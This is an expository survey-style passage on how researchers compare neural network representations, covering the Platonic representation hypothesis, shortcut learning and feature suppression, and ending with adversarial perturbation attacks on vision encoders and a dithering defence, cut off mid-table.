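Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at the relations between inputs in each. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the axes have no names and the networks may have different numbers of dimensions. To compare an image encoder with a language model, they give photographs to the encoder and the photographs' captions to the language model.

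One measure counts shared neighbours. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Luthra and colleagues used to compare training losses, covers all pairs of inputs, near and far. Subtract the average representation in each network, and let K_ij be the dot product of inputs i and j in network A and L_ij the same for network B. Then

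CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

If each representation is a single number, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers, which makes it easy to construct cases where the two measures disagree:

| Positions in network A | Positions in network B | Shared neighbours (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats 0, 1; dogs 10, 11; trucks 20, 21 | Cats 10, 11; dogs 0, 1; trucks 20, 21 | 1 | 0.25 |
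| Cats 0, 1, 3, 4; trucks 100, 101, 103, 104 | Cats 0, 3, 1, 4; trucks 100, 103, 101, 104 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the first row, both networks place each photograph next to the other one of its kind, but one network has cats in the middle and the other has dogs. In the second row, both networks have a large gap between cats and trucks, but they differ in which cats are closest together. In each row, a clustering algorithm would find the same categories in both networks. So neither measure directly tests whether two networks have the same categories.

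### Agreement between image encoders and language models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image encoders by which ten images each encoder placed nearest to each of 1,000 photographs of places. Encoders that did well on more of 19 classification tasks also had more of these neighbours in common. But 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained with contrastive losses, most on different image collections, many of which were synthetic. The weaker encoders may have had fewer neighbours in common because they were trained on such different images.

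The comparison between images and text, which used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, is more striking because the two kinds of network have no inputs in common. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the image encoders, including encoders trained without any text. The match was closer still for CLIP, which was trained on images together with their captions, but it weakened when CLIP was trained further to classify images.

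The highest score was only 0.16, so on average the networks shared between one and two of an image's ten neighbours. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of them (10/1,023) at any one pair of layers. The agreement is clearly above chance, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference between the networks.

The researchers also report that they began with CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They then switched to shared neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they chose the measure after seeing some results.

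### Correcting for chance

In Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the concern is that large networks can look alike by chance. For unrelated representations of n inputs, the expected CKA is about

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions the two networks use. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each network, chance alone gives 0.10. With 300 it gives 0.29. The chance level for shared neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the network.

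Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score will be higher even if no layer in one network corresponds to any layer in the other.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this at least 200 times and took as the threshold τ a score that only about 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded. The corrected score is

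(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, on the same number of Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
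| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs they place near each other, but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Their correction removed much of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs of networks were still more similar than chance on both local and global measures.

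### Whether the correction removed too much

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the researchers counted the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, so this measure is global but ignores exact distances. After the same correction for chance, it also rose with model capacity.

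They then gave a shared link less weight when its length differed between the two networks, and the trend became flatter at both scales. However, the stricter settings heavily penalize small differences. At the middle setting, a 1% difference in length already reduces a link's weight to 0.37.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the evidence from spanning trees look weaker. Every such tree must link each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the models studied, these links made up about 88% of the shared links. The tree measure therefore mostly measures the same thing as the local one. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but no trend with model size was established.

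Shi and colleagues also question whether the growth in CKA really disappeared. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the shuffled searches tend to find the layers where it is highest. Suppose the best match between two networks is 0.40, in a pair of layers where chance gives 0.10, while chance gives 0.30 in another pair. Correcting the maximum uses a threshold near 0.30 and reduces the score to 0.14. If the researchers had chosen the best-matching pair in advance, the correction would reduce it only to 0.33. The correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one if the highest chance level rises with model size faster than the best match does. For the first LLaMA models, it changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues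 had, the corrected CKA kept the direction of its original trend.

This explanation doesn't easily account for one result in Gröger and colleagues' table, where a bias-corrected version of CKA lost its whole trend. Shi and colleagues prove that this measure has a chance level of zero at every pair of layers, so correcting the maximum should hardly affect it. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity grows with capability, though both sides accept that shared neighbours increased in the original comparison.

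### Larger collections, newer models and better captions

According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that agreement on the ten nearest neighbours collapses in much larger collections of images. The ten nearest are the closest 1% of 1,000 photographs but the closest 0.001% of a million, which is a much finer test. Agreement stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the collection. Networks may therefore agree on which photographs are broadly similar to a given cat photograph without agreeing on which ten are most similar.

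Koepke and colleagues also reported that the link between capability and agreement did not extend to newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected the captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about what the image shows. They compared 21 language models with the image encoder DINOv3, and correlated each model's agreement with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

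| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Long captions written by people | 0.66 |
| The long captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend was strongest for the detailed human captions and remained when another model shortened them, so the quality of a caption seems to matter more than its length. Many of the 21 models belong to the same few families, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 21 independent models would. Agreement also correlated with accuracy on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on mathematical word problems. This is consistent with image and text models sharing knowledge about objects and scenes rather than a general ability to reason.

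With good captions, the score for separately trained image and language models rose above 0.3, higher than for CLIP, whose two encoders learned to match images with text. Two image encoders or two language models reached about 0.5, well above even the best image-language pairs, but they still shared only about half of their neighbours.

The shared structure seems to take up a small part of each representation. Herbst and colleagues reduced the language models' representations, which had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, to about 100 dimensions and kept most of the agreement.

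### Networks compared with people

People's categories don't come as lists of numbers, so researchers infer them from people's judgments. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of more than 40 language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people rated how typical particular items were of categories such as birds or furniture.

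Clusters of the models' word representations matched the human categories well above chance. The finer structure matched less well, as the similarity between a model's representations of an item and of its category's name correlated only weakly with people's ratings. Some fairly small BERT-type models matched the human categories better than much larger text generators, so larger models do not reliably match people better.

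Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models group things. They scored a grouping by

complexity + β · distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits needed to say which cluster an item belongs to. Eight items need 1 bit if they are divided into two clusters of four, and 2 bits if they are divided into four clusters of two. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β sets how much distortion counts in the score. By this score, the models' clusters were more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compression, while people keep distinctions that are useful in context.

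However, the distortion is measured with distances from the models' own representations, and the models' clusters come from k-means, which works by reducing this kind of distortion. Human categories would therefore probably score worse even if they were just as efficient by some human measure of similarity. The result shows that the two groupings differ, but it is weaker evidence that people give up efficiency for meaning.

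*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) reports that vision models don't capture all the levels of the human category hierarchy and are particularly weak at broad groupings based on meaning. In the study, people picked the odd one out of three images. Some sets tested fine distinctions within a category, and others tested broad ones, such as whether two different animals belong together when the third image shows a vehicle.

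This can be consistent with the finding that restricted Boltzmann machines and linear networks learn broad groups first, because those groups are broad in the sense that they account for much of the variation in the data. A lizard on a leaf, for example, may share more colours and textures with the leaf than with an elephant, although a person would group the two animals together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a model to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust existing vision models. After this moderate amount of extra training, the models agreed better with people at several levels of abstraction and did better on a range of other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of images.

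A network that generally agrees with people about a category can still differ from them on borderline cases, such as cartoon faces in Janini and Cichy's comparison of networks with the brain.

### Why learners agree

Huh and colleagues offer several reasons why a shared world would lead capable networks to similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Most of these reasons would explain equally well why networks might converge on something other than reality, such as the habits of people who post photographs online.

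Shared training data are hard to rule out as an explanation. Image encoders and language models may have no training files in common, but people produced both kinds of data, and they photograph and write about the same things and leave out the same things. In an older experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the first layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the last layers of one trained on photographs of places, with a small trained layer in between, and the combined network still performed well. This suggests that networks can develop compatible representations from different datasets, although people took the photographs in both.

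The amount of data matters too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. They propose that networks represent each object as a combination of a few attributes, with errors that shrink as examples accumulate. The errors seem to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have errors ten times as large. The sparse features that autoencoders extract from these representations often agreed better across images and text than the full representations did, which fits this explanation. However, common words may also differ from rare ones in other ways.

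The training objective affects which kind of agreement is possible. The spectral loss of HaoChen and colleagues makes the dot product of two representations match the ratio P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)), while InfoNCE makes it match the logarithm of that ratio. Taking the logarithm turns ratios of 1, 2 and 4 into 0, 0.69 and 1.39, which preserves their order but changes their spacing. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with enough data, networks trained with these two losses agree on every nearest neighbour while their CKA stays below 1. The pattern that Gröger and colleagues describe can therefore arise between two networks that have learned exactly the same relations.

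Two networks trained on the same data with the same objective can still represent inputs differently. Doubling one number in every representation and halving the weights applied to it leaves the output unchanged but changes the distances between inputs. For a linear network that reconstructs its input, Shi and colleagues prove that the random starting weights can determine this scaling, and that more data doesn't remove the difference. Penalizing large weights removes it. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions, so it is unclear how much this effect matters in practice.

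*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, and found some support for convergence, but within limits that depended on the architecture.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train many networks, changing only the data, the objective or the architecture each time. Most comparisons between image and text models use already trained models that differ in all three. Agreement between these models is the best evidence that their similarity comes from something outside the networks, because their inputs and architectures differ so much, but that source could be the world or people's descriptions of it.

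Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add an objection from philosophy. A state inside a network might respond to dogs and also to horses in poor light. Its responses alone don't settle whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and is always right. Comparing two networks doesn't help, because both might respond to the same horses and so agree perfectly on a category that isn't dogs.

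## Groupings that follow the wrong property

A network can find a grouping that exists in its data but isn't the one people wanted. Photographs of trucks often contain roads and photographs of cats usually don't, so sorting photographs by background will often sort them by object too. Sorting by background fails on a photograph of a cat on a road. Researchers call a property like the background a shortcut if a network relies on it instead of the intended category.

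The earlier example with four images needs only one change to produce this result. In the original version, the augmentations linked the two cats with a weight of 0.4 and the two grass images with a weight of 0.05. Suppose the crops are now so small that many of them show only grass or only road. Two patches of grass look alike whichever photographs they come from, so the two weights change places:

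| | Cat, grass | Cat, road | Truck, grass | Truck, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, grass | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Cat, road | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Truck, grass | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Truck, road | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The background division now has the eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.8, calculated from the first row with +1 for grass and −1 for road. With +1 for cats and −1 for trucks, the same row gives the object division an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.1. An encoder with two numbers per image therefore separates grass from road. Its loss is still −1.64, so the loss doesn't show that the grouping has changed. A linear probe for cats against trucks does no better than chance, because each cat has the same representation as a truck.

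With four numbers per image, the encoder would also represent the object, but less strongly than the background. The two backgrounds would lie at 0.89 and −0.89 along one direction, and the two objects at 0.32 and −0.32 along another. A probe could then identify the object, but k-means with two clusters would still group the images by background, into grass and road.

### Backgrounds

Lowe and colleagues, whose encoders grouped house numbers by colour and lettering, also tested the effect of backgrounds. They used ImageNet-9, a set of 4,050 photographs in nine classes, in versions where each object appears on a new background. The background came either from another photograph of the same class or from a random photograph. If an encoder grouped images only by object, the change would make no difference. The table gives the agreement between clusters and classes (adjusted mutual information,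 in %, averaged over six clustering methods):

| Network | Training | Same-class background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 (contrastive) | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 59 | 43 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 58 | 40 | 18 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| ViT-B | MoCo-v3 (contrastive) | 65 | 44 | 21 |
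| ViT-B | DINO | 73 | 61 | 11 |

The differences in the table come from unrounded scores. The three self-supervised ResNets lost an average of 15 points, against 11 for the supervised one, and all but one of the self-supervised encoders in the table lost more than the supervised network of the same design. Lowe and colleagues describe the difference as nearly twice as large for self-supervised encoders, which is too strong for the results in this table.

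The supervised encoders nevertheless had more information about backgrounds. When the researchers blacked out the object, clusters from the supervised ResNet agreed with the classes at 47%, and those from the self-supervised ones at 30% to 35%. Lowe and colleagues suggest that labels teach a network to prioritize the object over the background, whereas a network that must tell every photograph from every other one mixes the two. They think the transformer version of DINO is an exception because it learned to attend to the main object. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

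Clusters can also form at the wrong level of category. For photographs of plants and animals labeled at seven taxonomic levels, the clusters agreed best with class or order, such as birds or beetles, and much less with species.

### Cameras, hospitals and languages

These encoders are several years old and learned only from ImageNet. More recent tests have looked at image properties that a person would hardly notice.

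In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in images, such as the strength of JPEG compression. They classified each test image twice by its nearest neighbours. The first time, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. The second time, they reversed this. The encoders' accuracy differed between the two tests, so they were not ignoring compression.

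Such traces help a network predict labels and captions because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Training on labels or captions therefore encourages a network to encode the traces. Models in the DINO family, which are trained without labels, were less sensitive to them but still affected. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the remaining sensitivity to the training task, which uses two crops of the same photograph. Both crops come from the same camera and so share its traces.

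To test whether a network learns to detect compression when it predicts an image's class, researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and applied it to a varying share of the class's images. The larger the share, the better a ResNet-50 became at detecting compression. With a large share, it also became worse at recognising objects in ordinary images. When every training image had its class's setting, a map of the network's representations of two classes separated images by compression setting but mixed the two kinds of object almost completely. The network was trained with labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a network trained without them would rely on compression.

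DINOv3 represents a patch's position within the image more strongly than its predecessor, DINOv2. *INSID3* (2026) compared the two on matching corresponding points across photographs, such as the same ear on two different cats. At the loosest error tolerance, DINOv2 matched 66.8% of the points and DINOv3 only 59.8%. Removing the directions that represent position improved DINOv3's matching considerably and DINOv2's very little.

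Encoders for medical images can group them by hospital instead of disease, because laboratories stain tissue differently. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured this effect in ten encoders for microscope images. They used 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours had the same cancer type, and divided that by the number from the same centre. The ratio was below 1 for nine encoders, which means neighbours shared a centre more often than a cancer type. For the tenth, Virchow2, it was 1.2.

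These encoders clearly represented the centre. This can't be inferred from the ratio alone, because with five centres and five cancer types, an encoder that represented neither property would also score about 1. A linear classifier on the representations of Phikon-v2, one of these encoders, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier based on Phikon-v2 made a mistake, the neighbours responsible came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

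Text has the same problem. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that k-means on a mixture of senators' tweets and bill summaries produced clusters dominated by one source or the other. For Swiss court summaries in German and French, the direction of greatest variance separated the languages almost exactly. That division is correct, but it doesn't help a legal historian find cases about the same subject.

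### Feature suppression

An easy property, such as the background, can reduce an encoder's loss so much that the encoder never learns a harder one, such as the object. Researchers call this feature suppression. It can happen even in large encoders, which have hundreds of dimensions and so should have room for both properties.

Any property that two augmentations of a photograph share and the other photographs lack can satisfy a contrastive loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added such a property by attaching a random number to each image, which the augmentations left unchanged. If the number has 10 binary digits, or bits, it can take 1,024 values, and only about one of 1,023 other images will share it. At a low temperature, an encoder that uses only the number can then reduce the loss from 6.9 to about 0.6, which leaves little to gain from encoding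 the picture.

In the experiments, a few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning about the picture, with every contrastive loss and batch size tested. Larger batches help little because each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. The bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its whole input.

Another experiment used two handwritten digits on one canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the researchers varied the width of the other. They then tested how well a linear probe could read the small digit when it appeared alone:

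| Width of the other digit | Supervised | Contrastive, τ = 0.05 | Contrastive, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature the encoder learned almost nothing about the small digit when the other digit was large. The supervised scores show that the small digit was still legible.

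The lower temperature delays the failure, probably because the loss then depends mainly on the images that are hardest to tell apart. If two images have similar large digits, the small ones help to distinguish them. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reports a similar effect with pictures that vary in colour, texture and shape. When the images were easy to tell apart, the encoder represented colour well and the other two poorly. When the temperature was lower and the images were harder to tell apart, the pattern reversed. The encoder gained one feature at the expense of another, so these settings change which features it learns but don't make it learn all of them.

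*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that when the representation has few dimensions, an irrelevant feature with higher variance than the class suppresses the class. In the paper's experiments, adding dimensions reduced this effect, as in the four-image example.

The random bits and the giant digits are artificial. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) describes a case from ordinary training, although the encoder learned to match sound clips with their captions, so the training wasn't label-free. After extra training on speech, the encoder's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13% to 89%, but its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion fell from 35% to 21%. To match a clip with the word "seven", an encoder has to identify the spoken word but can ignore the tone of voice.

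Tonmoy added 29,428 training clips with captions that mention emotion, but emotion accuracy stayed at 21%. With a caption like "a man yelling, ducks nearby", the ducks are enough to find the right clip. Training on only 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in different emotional tones raised the accuracy to 51%. Since the sentences were the same, the encoder had to use the tone.

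The actors' recordings may also have resembled the test, which used acted speech. Tonmoy therefore went back to the 29,428 clips and rewrote the captions so that emotion distinguished them. With the same audio, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points over three runs. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the actors' recordings had raised accuracy by 30 points, so something else about them probably helped.

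### Human choices in unlabelled data

In the four-image example, whoever chose the crop size decided whether the encoder would sort by object or by background. Lao (2026) argues more generally in *Position* that data without labels can still carry human supervision.

Some of what an encoder learns without labels comes from how people frame photographs. A photographer puts the cat in the middle of the picture, so two random crops usually show parts of the same cat. Lao notes that an image search for "tiger" returns mostly standard poses, and one for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. People also decide which images belong in a collection. The makers of ImageNet gathered its photographs class by class, and an encoder trained on them without the labels still benefits from that work. People choose the augmentations too. Flipping a photograph of a cat from left to right still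 leaves a picture of a cat, but flipping a road sign can change its meaning.

Lao also surveyed how computer vision researchers use the word "unsupervised". Among 287 papers with that word in the title at the CVPR conference from 2020 to 2025, a growing share relied on a network that someone else had already trained. A few families, including DINO, CLIP, MoCo and SwAV, accounted for much of this. One of them, CLIP, learned from captions. Several papers that seem to discover objects without labels may therefore owe their results to the same encoder, which would make them weaker independent evidence than their number suggests. The survey describes research habits and doesn't measure how much supervision the images themselves contain.

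In a comparison of DINO-family models, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose as the models trained on more object-centred images but fell when the larger collection contained more generic ones. Lao attributes the fall to the training loss, which requires similar representations for two crops of a street scene even if one shows a car and the other a tree. But ImageNet consists mostly of object-centred photographs, so it favours encoders trained on similar pictures. This makes the fall weaker evidence that the encoders became worse in general.

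Some useful regularities don't come from people. An encoder can learn about depth because two views of a scene have to fit the same three-dimensional geometry, and it can separate a dog from a lawn because the dog moves independently. Lao accepts this and asks only that researchers state which regularities a method depends on. A broader objection is that all learning requires assumptions, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is largely verbal. Lao replies that if assumptions are unavoidable, that is a reason to disclose them. Two practical objections are that a method may as well exploit photographers' habits if its data will always have them, and that performance matters more than what a method is called. Lao answers both in the same way. A last worry is that more attention to assumptions would split the field, but Lao expects it to make comparisons fairer.

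The proposed checklist of training data and augmentations would take researchers little effort, but the proposal uses the word "supervision" for very different things. A photographer who centres a cat gives the network a hint that the picture contains one object, but not that the object belongs with other cats. Choosing photographs class by class comes much closer to supplying the categories.

### Rare categories

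An encoder or a clustering algorithm can also miss a category that has few examples. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs of cats and 10 of lynxes. Their representations form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 4 apart. K-means places cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Compared with using a single centre, separating the lynxes from the cats reduces this total by about 160, while dividing the cats into two halves reduces it by about 640. K-means therefore splits the cats and groups the lynxes with them, despite the visible gap between the species.

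*Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) describes the same tendency of k-means to place most centres near common classes and few near rare ones. This matters if most categories are rare, as they are in Brill's percolation model.

A rare category also takes more data to learn. The threshold for principal component analysis, described in the section on phase transitions, depends on how much variance the clusters add along the line between their centres. Two equally common clusters whose centres are 4 apart add a variance of 4. If only 1% of the examples are lynxes, the two clusters add 0.16. In 1,000 dimensions, the lower variance raises the threshold from about 63 examples to about 40,000, about 400 of them lynxes.

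In methods that learn cluster vectors during training, many of the vectors may also collapse into near-duplicates. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) counted how many vectors remained distinct, treating those less than about 13 degrees apart as the same. Of DINO's 60,000 vectors, 908 remained distinct, fewer than the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k. In the part of DINOv2 that handles whole images, 98% had collapsed. The vectors drift together early in training because this lowers the loss. They stayed distinct when the researchers trained them separately from the encoder, and the encoder did better on later tasks in several settings.

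With fewer distinct clusters, fewer are available for rare categories, and Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work that links the collapse to worse results on unbalanced data. But the number of distinct clusters doesn't show which categories an encoder has lost. A linear probe normally uses the representation, which may still separate the lynxes from other categories even without a cluster vector for them.

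### What the remedies achieve

Changing the augmentations is the simplest remedy when the unwanted property is easy to alter. Stojnić and colleagues found that colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey together greatly reduced a supervised ResNet-50's sensitivity to camera traces. Its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions. DINOv2 uses the same three augmentations, which may be why it is among the least sensitive encoders. Other properties, such as a cat's background or a laboratory's stain, are harder to alter realistically.

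Researchers can also rebalance the data. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed in how strongly the subject was related to the camera settings. Encoders recognised objects best when trained on the set with the weakest relation and worst when trained on the set with the strongest. Another proposal, from the long-tailed learning paper, is to add images from outside the collection that resemble its rare classes.

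Another option is to change the training objective. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages. In each stage, the model is meant to learn features it missed earlier without losing those it has already learned.

A trained encoder can be corrected without retraining. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for German texts and −3 for French texts, and the second is 1 for tax cases and −1 for divorces. A German tax case is then 6 away from a French tax case but 2 away from a German divorce. Subtracting each language's average puts the two tax cases at the same point. Fan and colleagues used a more careful version of this method, called LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify the language while changing the representations as little as possible.

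In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the matching document rose from 18% to 83%. On a mixture of bills and newspaper articles, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and topics rose from 0.17 to 0.33 for one encoder, still far from the value of 1 that indicates perfect agreement. Performance on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall, but some gains were negligible.

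LEACE requires a label for the source or language of each text. If the texts from one source are mostly about taxes, removing information about the source also removes some information about the topic. LEACE also leaves in place any unwanted property that nobody has labeled. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) studies the harder problem of correcting representations without these labels.

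Earlier research on images found that removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Stojnić and colleagues saw the opposite with camera traces. When they added a linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide only the JPEG settings, the encoders also became less sensitive to other traces.

The hospital problem has been harder to fix. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders and found none fully robust to a change of medical centre. Performance still dropped from one centre to another after they had both standardised the stain colours in the images and corrected the representations for differences between centres.

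## Input changes that move an example into another category

An encoder that groups photographs by background will miscategorize a cat photographed on a road. An attacker can deliberately cause the same error with almost any photograph of a cat by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, shows a photograph of a robin that a network classifies correctly with 98% confidence. After changes of less than 4 levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, the image still looks the same, but the network puts it in the wrong category.

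### How gradients find the change

An attacker uses the gradient as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead.

Suppose a photograph has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and an attacker wants to raise one number in its representation. Raising any single pixel value by 1 would shift that number by 0.001, up for half of the pixels and down for the rest. If every pixel value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the number shifts by about 0.004. If the attacker instead raises the pixels that push the number up and lowers the others, all the effects add up and the number rises by 1.5. The second change is no more visible than the first, but its effect is almost 400 times as large.

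In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes many small steps, often about 50:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x))).

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and α is the step size. The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

Computing the gradient requires a copy of the network, which makes this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only the network's outputs, or computes the change on a different network and hopes that it also works on the target. Many self-supervised encoders are free to download, so a white-box attack on them is realistic.

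### Attacks without labels

L doesn't have to involve a class. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, searched for the change δ that makes an image's representation least similar to the original one. They minimised

cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ),

where f is the encoder and μ is the average representation. Subtracting μ matters because all representations may share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted.

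A classifier or an image search built on a frozen encoder receives only the representation, so one change can disrupt both. Pulfer and colleagues demonstrated this with the smallest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer that computes one representation for the whole image and one for each small patch. Their changes had a typical size of 1% of the brightness range. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier and the score of a segmentation system, which assigns a class to every pixel:

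| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Aimed at the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Aimed at the segmentation system | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Label-free, whole-image representation | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Label-free, patch representations | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The label-free attack on the patches damaged performance on each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task. Ordinary image damage had much less effect, with accuracy still at 95.8% after strong JPEG compression.

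The same method reduced DINOv2's score for finding photographs of the same building from 82.1% to 0.6%. When CLIP classified images by comparing them with written class names, its accuracy fell from 56% to 0.03%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the attack moved images away from their correct class rather than just making CLIP's predictions random.

An attacker can also choose where the representation ends up. If the attacker reduces the distance between f(x + δ) and the representation of a particular truck photograph, every system built on the frozen encoder will tend to treat the cat image like the truck photograph. The attacker doesn't need to know which classes the system uses. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses another image's representation as the target and reports success against encoders from ten self-supervised methods.

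These attacks depend on the encoder. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, changes computed for one encoder transferred only moderately to others, with no clear pattern. Retraining the whole encoder for a new task also greatly weakened the attacks. On a ten-class test, an attack computed on the public DINOv2 model left a classifier with 0.2% accuracy when its encoder was unchanged and 92.4% when the whole encoder had been retrained. When only a small set of added weights had been trained, a common way to save computation, accuracy was 10.4%.

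### Cleaning the image first

One defence that takes little computation is to process each image before it reaches the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on a DINOv2 classifier. Dithering, an old printing technique, rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, which keeps the average brightness of an area roughly the same. The researchers tested it against PGD and a stronger attack, SIA, which computes its changes from many resized, rotated and noisy copies of the image to help them survive processing.

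| Processing | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Left-right flip | 94.8% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
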